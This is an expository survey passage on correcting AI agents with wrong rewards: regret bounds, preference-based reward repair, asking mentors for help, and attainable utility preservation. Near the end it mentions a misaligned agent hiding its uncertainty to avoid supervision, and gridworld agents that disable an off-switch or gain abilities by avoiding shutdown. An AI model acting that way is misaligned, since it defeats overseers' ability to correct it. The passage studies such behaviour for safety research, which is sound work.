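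Choosing the tasks would help the agent far more. Amin and colleagues describe an environment in which each state offers two actions, staying put or moving to a reference state worth 0. The person stays wherever θ + R is positive, so one demonstration shows whether θ is above or below −R in every state, and the agent sets that threshold by choosing R. Four demonstrations are enough to find every entry of θ to within 0.1, however many states there are. Few agents can rebuild their environment this way, but a designer could set up test tasks for the same purpose.

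The protocol is also demanding, because the person must evaluate a whole policy and supply exact occupancies. In a second version, the person sees only one run of the policy. Because the reward from a single run depends partly on luck, the person checks individual actions and counts a mistake when an action's Q-value under the optimal policy is more than e below the highest value attainable from that state. The person then demonstrates a run from that state, since a run from the beginning might never reach it. One demonstrated run is also a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the agent averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut. For d = 10, e = 0.1 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, Amin and colleagues' formula gives batches of 34 mistakes. The mistake bound is more than 30 times as large as before and grows as 1/e², apart from logarithmic factors.

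### From mistakes to cumulative regret

Suppose all task rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that θ + R lies between −2 and 2. Since the occupancies sum to 1, every policy's value also lies between −2 and 2, and no task can cost the agent more than 4. The M mistakes then cost at most 4M, and each remaining task costs at most e. Over T tasks,

cumulative regret ≤ 4M + eT

With a fixed tolerance e, the second term grows linearly with the number of tasks T, so a designer who wants sublinear regret has to lower e as T grows. Setting e = 1/T keeps the second term at 1 and makes the first grow in proportion to log T.

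| Tasks (with d = 10) | Bound with e = 0.1 | Bound with e = 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,260 | 10,340 |
| 1,000,000 | 104,260 | 14,390 |

The lower tolerance gives a better bound in the longer game, but only if the designer can notice a regret of one millionth in a task. For 1,000 tasks, both bounds exceed the largest possible regret of 4,000, so neither is informative.

Counting every mistake as 4 units of regret is also pessimistic, since many mistakes are barely above the tolerance. An analysis that only counts mistakes can't give a much better bound, because a mistake with very large regret may come late. Gollapudi and colleagues make the same point about cutting-plane algorithms in general, which may quickly find a cut that passes close to the hidden point without guaranteeing that later cuts will be as close. A tighter bound on total regret requires an algorithm that limits the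 sizes of the mistakes as well as their number.

### Regret that stops growing

Gollapudi and colleagues bound total regret directly for a problem that others call online inverse linear optimisation. In each round, the learner receives a menu of options, each described by d attributes, recommends one, and then observes which one the person prefers. The person ranks options by a fixed hidden weighting of the attributes, and the learner never observes an option's value or the size of its mistake. Their example is a map service that suggests routes to a user whose weighting of travel time, traffic, turns and distance is unknown. The tasks of Amin and colleagues have the same form, with policies as the options and occupancies as their attributes.

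Let w be the hidden weights, ŵ the learner's estimate, x the person's choice and x̂ the learner's recommendation. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, use the identity

(ŵ − w) · (x̂ − x) = w · (x − x̂) + ŵ · (x̂ − x)

The first term on the right is the regret of the round. The second is never negative, because x̂ is the best option under ŵ. Any algorithm that keeps the sum of the left-hand sides small therefore keeps regret small, and standard methods from online learning do this. The earliest gave regret of order √T. Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to order d log T, and Sakaue and colleagues reached the same order with an algorithm whose computation per round doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

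Gollapudi and colleagues also found a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it grows exponentially in d log d and is roughly ten billion for ten attributes. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) lowered the bound to order d for any number of rounds. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, then reached order √d with a randomised algorithm, though with a constant of about two million and no useful limit on running time. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, removed both drawbacks. When the weights and options have length at most 1, their deterministic algorithm keeps total regret below 13√d however long the game lasts. With ten attributes, that limit is about 41, while a single round can add up to 2.

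No algorithm can improve on the order √d. Suppose each hidden weight is 1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and each of the first d rounds involves only one attribute, a new one each time. The learner guesses wrong with probability 1/2 in each of these rounds and loses 2/√d when it does, so its expected total loss is √d.

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm moves its estimate in the direction of the difference between the person's choice and its own, taking shorter steps in directions it has already learned about. Earlier algorithms of this kind never reversed this shortening, so they could shorten their steps only a little each time, which added a factor of √d to their bounds. The new algorithm reverses a shortening once the estimate has moved far from where it was at the time.

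This result also tightens the bound for Amin and colleagues' tasks. Each policy's task reward can serve as one more attribute, with a hidden weight of 1. After rescaling, the total regret on tasks with a demonstration is at most about 18(d + 1). For d = 10 this is about 200, compared with the 4,260 obtained by counting a regret of 4 for each of 1,065 mistakes. If the person still ignores regret below e, the other tasks add at most eT, as before. Over 10,000 tasks with e = 0.1, the bound falls from 5,260 to about 1,200, of which 1,000 is for regret too small for the person to correct.

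A designer who can list the possible rewards does not need geometry. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider questions with many correct answers. The learner sees one correct answer to each question, called the demonstration, and knows only that the rule for correctness is on a list of N candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues adapt their method as follows. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the largest total weight. After the learner sees the demonstration, candidates that reject it have their weight set to zero. Candidates that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's answer have their weight doubled.

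The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the doubling adds no more weight than the deletions remove, and the total never rises. The true candidate's weight doubles at every mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed N, so M is at most log₂ N. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Joshi and colleagues prove that fitting the demonstrator's answers by maximum likelihood, the usual way to fine-tune language models on examples, can fail in the same setting.

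Kleinberg and colleagues extend the method to infinite lists by starting later candidates with smaller weights and bringing them in gradually. With one choice of settings, the learner makes at most 58 mistakes if the true candidate is the millionth on the list. This partly addresses the worry that a designer's list might omit the true reward, but the true reward still has to be somewhere on the infinite list. Their results cover rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong.

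### Repairing a proxy with preferences

People often can't demonstrate the best policy, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from the designer's proxy reward and learn a correction from such comparisons. The repaired reward is

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where g starts at zero. In each iteration, the agent trains a policy on the repaired reward. The person then compares trajectories from this policy with trajectories from a reference policy, which might be a simple rule or a policy from earlier use, and the algorithm refits g to all the comparisons so far.

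In the press example, the reference policy might be the long route. After seeing a run in which the short route breaks the press, the designer prefers the long one. Either raising the reward for the long route or lowering it for the short one could account for this preference. The algorithm favours lowering the reward for the short route, on the assumption that harmful proxies usually overrate something bad. It also favours keeping g close to zero where the proxy already agrees with the designer's preference. Both tendencies weaken over time, so enough comparisons can override them.

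Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a version of this method has cumulative regret of order √T over T iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the total reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, with known limits on the size of the features and the weights. It also assumes that a person comparing two trajectories prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is how much more true reward the first earns. The proof covers both known and unknown transitions, but when they are unknown, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions.

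The bound includes a factor κ that reflects how little a comparison reveals when one option is far better than the other. If the limits allow total rewards of up to 5, κ is about 150, and at 10 it is about 22,000. The average regret per iteration still falls as T grows, but with constants this large the bound may not be useful until after many iterations.

The experiments used the same four benchmarks as Pan and colleagues' study of flawed proxies.

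| Benchmark | Flaw in the proxy | Policy that optimises the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules even when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Highway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the ramp so that other cars can't merge |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered while the agent is at the sprinkler | Never waters all the tomatoes |

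The repaired rewards led to policies that beat the reference policy in all four benchmarks. Within the number of preference comparisons tested, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds of repair, it was well ahead of the alternatives in every benchmark except traffic, where it tied with one. These results are averages over three random seeds, and the preferences were simulated from the true reward, not collected from people. In the insulin benchmark, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so some exploitable errors remained.

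The regret bound does not cover the tested version of the algorithm. The proof requires the algorithm to check whether the current policy and the reference policy could each still be optimal, and whether comparing them would be nearly as informative as comparing any other pair. If either check fails, the algorithm has to compare the most informative pair instead. Finding that pair is intractable in the benchmarks, so the tested version always compares the current policy with the reference policy. If both policies count towards regret, this version has linear regret whenever the reference policy is suboptimal, because it runs that policy in every iteration.

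Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, in the simpler version, once the learned policy stops changing from one iteration to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Its regret is then no greater than the reference policy's, but the theorem does not bound the losses before that point. The theorem also assumes noiseless preferences that depend on each trajectory's regret, whereas the simulated people in the experiments made noisy choices based on total reward.

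### When the corrections are wrong

A single wrong demonstration can invalidate the ellipsoid algorithm's guarantee, just as a wrong answer about the press penalty invalidates a guarantee over a reward set. If the true penalty is 1.5 but a wrong demonstration has led the robot to discard every value above 1, later corrections never restore those values. The robot then makes a mistake in every later task where the right route depends on whether the penalty is above 1.2.

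Some algorithms can detect wrong corrections. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study menus such as "choose any three of these ten items", where each choice implies that some items matter more to the person than others. If the choices imply that X matters more than Y, Y more than Z and Z more than X, at least one choice was wrong, and the algorithm starts again. With C wrong choices, its regret is of order (C + 1)d log d, and it works without being given C in advance. The method relies on the structure of these menus, which the policies of an MDP generally lack.

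Other bounds depend on D, the total value the person loses over the game by choosing suboptimal options. Sakaue and colleagues proved regret of order d log T + √(D d log T). *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removed the dependence on T and gives a bound of order √d + d^(1/4) √D for weights and options in the unit ball. Both bounds are on regret against the person's actual choices. Regret under the true reward also includes the person's own losses, which adds D. If the person loses 0.01 per round on average, D is 10,000 after a million rounds, while the second bound comes to about 180 before constants. The agent ends up nearly as good as the person, but its regret under the true reward can still grow linearly with T.

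Random errors do much less damage than systematic ones because independent errors eventually cancel out, while a person who always misjudges the same thing gives the agent consistent evidence for the wrong reward. Sakaue also considers a learner that predicts the value of an option and then hears whether its guess was too high or too low. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the total error stays of order √d/(1 − 2p)² however long the game lasts. Compared with perfect answers, this bound is about 1.6 times as large when 10% of answers are wrong and 25 times as large when 40% are wrong.

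Algorithms can allow for people's systematic errors if they have a good model of how people behave. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate that model has to be. They first show that when actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but whose reward the algorithm still infers wrongly. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely to happen in practice.

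Their second result bounds the error in the inferred reward parameters. It assumes, roughly, that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Under this condition, the expected squared error is at most 2/k times the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant k measures how strongly the condition holds. For a given k, the bound shrinks as the model gets closer to the person's behaviour.

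The guarantee can still be weak. For a person with slightly wrong beliefs about how the environment works, Hong and colleagues' bound on the divergence contains 1/(1 − γ)². With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and transition probabilities that are off by a total of 0.01, the divergence can be as high as 800 under this bound. Unless k is very large, the resulting limit on the reward error is higher than any error that could occur.

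The measured errors were much smaller. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated the role of chance, were short-sighted or were still learning the task, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed model came closer to a policy trained to imitate these players. But the only unknown in this game was the position of the landing pad, so the experiment is weak evidence about rewards with many unknown parts.

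An accurate model of behaviour doesn't help if the person never notices the loss. Amin and colleagues say a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising people, but regret under the true reward includes losses that nobody notices. A designer who doesn't know that the short route endangers the press will approve it every time, and may demonstrate it. The robot then loses 8.1 units in every task but makes no mistakes by Amin and colleagues' count.

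## Why irreversible actions defeat learning from correction

The mistake bounds for repeated correction count the loss in each task separately, because Amin and colleagues give every task its own starting distribution.

Suppose each round in the ten-round factory is a separate task, and the robot takes the shortcut that breaks the machine. The shortcut is the best policy for the first task alone. Afterwards no action earns anything under objective A, so no later choice counts as a mistake. The robot's mistake count is therefore zero, which satisfies any mistake bound, even though its regret over the whole game is 8.9.

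The step from mistakes to cumulative regret relied on each task adding at most 4 to the regret. In a single environment that persists across rounds, one bad action can add regret in every later round, so one mistake can make regret grow linearly with the number of rounds T. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it has this effect.

Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning rely on assumptions that exclude traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones: someone periodically resets the agent, the agent can get from any state to any other, or regret is measured taking the agent's earlier errors as given. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can try everything and still have low regret. Kosoy points out that an algorithm built for sublinear regret under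 resets, across a wide enough class of environments, eventually enters every trap it encounters because it explores at random.

### Two doors

A small example shows that better learning can't solve the problem. A robot must immediately go through either a left or a right door and can never return. The true objective is either "left" or "right", and the robot doesn't know which. It earns 1 in each of T rounds behind the matching door and nothing behind the other.

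Let p be the probability that the robot's policy chooses the left door. The best policy for either objective earns T, so

Expected regret if the objective is "left" = (1 − p)T

Expected regret if the objective is "right" = pT

The robot has no information about the objective when it chooses, so p is the same in both lines. The two regrets add up to T, so the larger one is at least T/2. Every policy therefore has a worst-case expected regret of at least T/2, and tossing a fair coin achieves exactly that.

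The calculation doesn't depend on anything that happens after the choice, so the result holds for every way of correcting the robot afterwards. Even if the designer reveals the objective in round two with a perfect demonstration, the robot can't use it. If the robot returned to the corridor after every round, the same correction would limit its total expected regret to 1/2.

Partial information before the choice helps, but even a hint that is right 99% of the time leaves a worst-case regret of 0.01T, which still grows linearly. Regret is sublinear only if the chance of taking the wrong door shrinks towards zero as T grows.

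Now suppose the robot can wait in the corridor, losing at most 1 per round, and the designer reveals the objective by the end of round k. A robot that waits for the answer and then takes the matching door loses nothing after round k, so its regret is at most k. Waiting therefore has a lower worst-case regret than tossing a coin when k is below T/2. With T = 1,000 and k = 10, the worst case falls from 500 to 10.

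To keep regret low, the robot must therefore either have the information it needs before the irreversible step or be able to postpone that step. Postponing works only if both doors stay open while the robot waits and the designer gives guidance before it chooses. If the designer reacted only to mistakes, the robot would wait forever.

If the person in Amin and colleagues' protocol judged each proposed policy before the robot moved, and also considered the effects on later tasks, a bad proposal would do no harm. But the person would have to check all T proposals, because the last mistake could come at any time even when the number of mistakes is bounded. Several researchers have asked whether an agent that decides for itself when to ask needs far fewer checks.

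### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's example of a trap has the same structure as the two doors. One action gives a reward of 1 each round the agent takes it, and the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has linear regret in at least one of them.

In each round of Kosoy's solution, the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor, whose action affects the environment just as the agent's own would. After delegating, the agent sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. Kosoy calls an advisor "sane" if it never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run and, in every state, has at least some fixed probability ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

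The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. From time to time, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the policy that is optimal under it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action. If none does, the action is safe, because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor's choice then helps the agent distinguish the hypotheses, because the planned action has a probability above ε under one and zero under another. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

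With a discount factor of γ, the agent in effect plans over T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). For a million steps, that is about 32 delegations, ignoring constant factors. The agent can also end up performing much better than its advisor. For example, in a bandit problem, where no action does lasting harm, an advisor who chooses completely at random counts as sane.

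The constants in Kosoy's bound are large, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes an optimal action one time in ten, the bound is below the largest possible regret only when the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps, even if an unspecified constant in the bound equals 1. The agent must also know the horizon in advance, because its settings depend on the horizon's length.

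Kosoy's agent knows the reward function and is uncertain only about the environment, which is a more serious limitation for a designer with a wrong reward. In an earlier essay, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knows both the environment and the reward, and the agent knows neither. The agent can still obtain almost all of the attainable value over a long enough horizon, but it needs a better advisor. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, when only the advisor sees the reward, the advisor must be more likely to take the optimal action than any other.

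The earlier essay also sets a limit on the loss from bad advice. Over a horizon of t steps, the agent delegates about t^(2/3) times, so the average loss per delegation, as a share of total value, must shrink faster than t^(−2/3). A mistake that wastes one step loses only about 1/t of the total and is harmless. A trap can destroy a fixed share of the total, so the advisor's chance of entering one must shrink as the horizon grows. If the advisor is also uncertain about the environment, the agent does about as well as the advisor's beliefs allow. An advisor who doesn't know the objective can't help in the two-door corridor.

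### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption for an agent that never meets exactly the same situation twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace it with an assumption about similarity. At each step the agent sees an input of n numbers, then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff, which the agent never observes, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

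The similarity assumption, called local generalization, is that advice carries over to nearby inputs. If the agent copies what the mentor would do at another input, its payoff differs from the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

This is not enough on its own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of queries is sublinear, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so catastrophe is nearly certain even though the mentor would always avoid it. Their proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong action there has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance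 of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy therefore also has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent then works as follows:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, using the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for a similar input at which the mentor took this same action. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold, the agent asks and copies the answer.
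3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the threshold limits the harm from each one. If the threshold shrinks as T grows, the total chance of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own goes to zero, as the two-door example requires.

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets. They run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the agent takes the wrong door and the mentor takes the right one, the comparison therefore includes the reward the agent loses in every later round.

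The proof splits regret into two parts. The first measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent visits, and the second measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. In a familiar state, a wrong action shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the threshold. Adding up these shifts bounds the chance that the agent leaves the mentor's path, and leaving it adds at most T to the regret.

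Suppose one number describes each state, L is 1 and T is 100 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the threshold is 1/10,000 and the agent takes about 100 wrong actions. The chance of leaving the mentor's path is then about 1%, so regret is about a million, or 1% of T. The agent also asks for help about a million times.

| | Regret | Queries | Queries in a million steps, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
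| Kosoy, finite list of hypotheses | T^(3/4) | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), catastrophe only | T^(−1/(2n+1)), as a probability | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | 100,000 if n = 1; 720,000 if n = 10 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), total reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | 32,000 if n = 1; 530,000 if n = 10 |

The rates get worse with n because the agent must cover the whole space of situations with queries. If each number runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is a tenth, the agent needs about ten queries in one dimension and about ten billion in ten dimensions. With n = 10, the 2025 agent would need about 10⁴⁴ steps before it asked in only 1% of them. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect giving the agent data before it starts would help considerably.

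The agent in the 2025 result never uses a reward function, so it behaves the same way whatever the true reward is, and the regret bound holds simultaneously for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. This is the result's most useful feature for a designer who may have written the wrong reward. The agent can have low regret without knowing the objective because the mentor's actions provide the information it needs.

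However, this regret is measured against the mentor, so it leaves out any loss from the mentor's own mistakes, such as forgetting about the press. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Can agents tell when a situation is unfamiliar?

Both algorithms that use similarity need exact distances between situations, in a description where nearby situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, a program that recognises inputs unlike those seen before, and call building one a major open problem. They give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that treats 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same is wrong. A factory robot whose sensors don't register the press has the same problem. It can't distinguish a floor with a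 press beside the route from a floor without one, so it doesn't ask for help.

An imperfect detector weakens the guarantee quickly. Suppose the robot recognises the two doors as unfamiliar 99% of the time and then gets the right answer, but otherwise picks a door at random. Its expected regret is 0.005T, which is again linear in T. If it faces 100 such choices, with an independent 1% chance of missing each, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

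Real detectors do much worse than this in at least one relevant test. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right-hand wall. Trinh and colleagues then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help whenever it seemed uncertain about its next action. Asking improved its score, but it rarely asked near the coin and mostly asked at the wall, after it had run past the coin.

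Trinh and colleagues also tried a standard anomaly detector on the game's images and on the agent's internal representation of them. It did better than measuring uncertainty about actions, but no better than asking at random moments. To find out why, they trained two helpers directly on the altered levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper given the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). They infer that the agent had no internal representation of the coin. The coin's position had never affected the reward separately from the wall's, so learning it would not have increased the agent's reward.

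The same thing could happen with a wrong reward function. If the reward leaves out the press, training gives the robot no incentive to represent the press, so its internal state may give no warning in exactly the cases where the reward is wrong.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up in which the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help. The more sophisticated detectors still failed to beat random asking. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that had played for a long time without success had probably already asked. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Asking for help after going through the wrong door would be too late.

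CoinRun is one game with a small yellow object, so detection may be easier in other settings, but choosing a detector for a new setting is itself difficult. *SABRE* (2026) tested detectors for models that combine images and language, and found that the best detector in one domain can rate ordinary inputs as stranger than real outliers in another. Its remedy uses a small labelled sample from the new domain, so someone must already have examples of what will count as unusual there. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies alarms based on whether a change of state looks reversible. It warns that such alarms can't guarantee safety, because missed alarms allow dangerous actions and false ones lead operators to ignore the alarms.

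Agents can also reduce harm without a reliable detector by stopping when they are unsure. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents built on 12 language models to quit tasks when they lacked confidence. Average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. This is encouraging for everyday use, but an average improvement doesn't limit the loss when an agent should have quit and didn't.

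Another objection is that a misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision. Plaut agrees, and intends the method for training agents, not for catching ones that already have the wrong goal. An agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it do better. People respond slowly, so even a willing agent may have to wait. Plaut therefore wants agents to do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. This requires that such a policy exists and that waiting doesn't itself permanently rule out other options.

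## Why keeping options open can keep regret low

An agent with nobody to ask can still prepare for a later correction. It may not know which objective the designer will reveal, but it can avoid actions that would make most objectives unreachable. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent can keep regret low this way with no information about the true reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. The designer will notice mistakes and correct the reward.
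2. From then on, what matters is the attainable value of R* in the state the agent has reached.
3. The attainable values of different rewards tend to rise and fall together.
4. An agent that protects the attainable values of arbitrary rewards will therefore tend to protect that of R*.

The focus on attainable value follows from the definition of regret. If the designer corrects the reward perfectly after k steps, then

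Regret = (true reward missed in the first k steps) + γᵏ × (shortfall in the attainable value of R*)

where the shortfall is relative to the state the best policy would have reached by then. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the first ten steps are worth at most 9.6 out of a possible 100. Nearly all the regret an early correction could still prevent is therefore in the second term.

If no one ever corrects the agent, protecting options achieves much less. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Turner said the agent would then just pursue a modest version of the wrong objective indefinitely.

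The claim that the attainable values of different objectives rise and fall together began as an intuition. A broken machine interferes with every objective that uses the machine, and spilt paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal explanation of why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should help with the right goal.

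### Flexibility in economics

Economists studied the value of open options long before this. In 1964 Tjalling Koopmans argued that people who don't yet know their future preferences have a reason to choose a set of options over a fixed plan. David Kreps formalized the idea in 1979 by modeling people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose they never consider a menu worse for having more items, and items that add nothing to one menu also add nothing to a larger menu containing it. Kreps proved that people with these preferences act as if they imagined a range of future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each, and added up the values of those items. If rewards replace tastes and the available policies replace the menu, this total is attainable value summed over possible rewards.

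Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to land development in 1974. If development is irreversible and better information will arrive later, even someone indifferent to risk has to reduce the expected benefit of developing now to account for the lost option.

Arrow and Fisher's calculation uses probabilities for the benefits that might turn out to matter. Turner and colleagues' proposal uses arbitrary rewards in place of those probabilities.

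### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues turned the argument into a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies the proxy reward R and a list of auxiliary rewards, which need not include R*. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest value the agent can attain under auxiliary reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards

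Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ roughly reflects how wrong the designer thinks the proxy might be. A cautious designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

In the ten-round factory, suppose the auxiliary rewards are A, which needs the machine, and C, which doesn't. If the robot does nothing in round one, it can still earn 9 under each, which sum to a scale of 18. The shortcut breaks the machine and lowers the attainable value of A from 9 to 0, a penalty of 9. The detour changes neither value. The AUP reward is therefore 1 − λ/2 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 0.2. The detour also preserves the machine for objective B, which wasn't one of the auxiliary rewards. If C were the only auxiliary reward, the shortcut would have no penalty and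 the robot would take it.

Dividing by the scale cancels the effect of multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by 100, but it doesn't help if only some of them are in different units. If C alone is in cents, the scale becomes 909, the machine's loss is about 1% of that, and λ has to exceed 10 before the robot takes the detour. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by drawing every auxiliary reward from the same range.

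The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise changes that happen anyway, such as a clock's hands moving. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted can reward the agent for undoing its own work. For example, a robot that earns reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would then have a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

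The baseline of doing nothing can itself be harmful. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also occur if it did nothing. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Turner discussed on AXRP, an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will then break a vase unless the agent shuts the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so shutting the door counts as a change and is penalized. Similarly, doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car leads to a crash.

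AUP also penalises increases in attainable value. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that gains abilities by avoiding shutdown becomes harder to correct. But the penalty also discourages harmless gains.

### The gridworld experiments

The first tests, from 2019, used five small grids in which an agent could move in four directions or do nothing. In each grid, either the task or some version of the penalty could lead the agent to cause one particular side effect. By default, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state an independent random number between 0 and 1.

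The experiments compared AUP with ordinary reinforcement learning, with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. AUP itself avoided all five side effects.

| Task | Side effect to avoid | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck | Ordinary learning |
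| Damage | Bumping into a person | Ordinary learning |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Ordinary learning; relative reachability; AUP looking one step ahead; AUP compared with the starting state; AUP penalising only decreases |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP compared with never having acted |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP compared with the starting state |

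The version that passed every task had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. It compared what would happen if it acted once and then waited with what would happen if it waited the whole time. The version that looked only one step ahead learned without such a model and failed one task.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values are correlated, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of rewards to find one resembling "don't have side effects". But they expect relative reachability would pass all five tasks if it used the same baseline and penalised increases as well as decreases. The comparison therefore supports those two design choices more than it supports using random rewards instead of a direct measure of reachability.

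When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's AUP reward for reaching it was 1 − λ. With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even ordinary movement incurred a large penalty.

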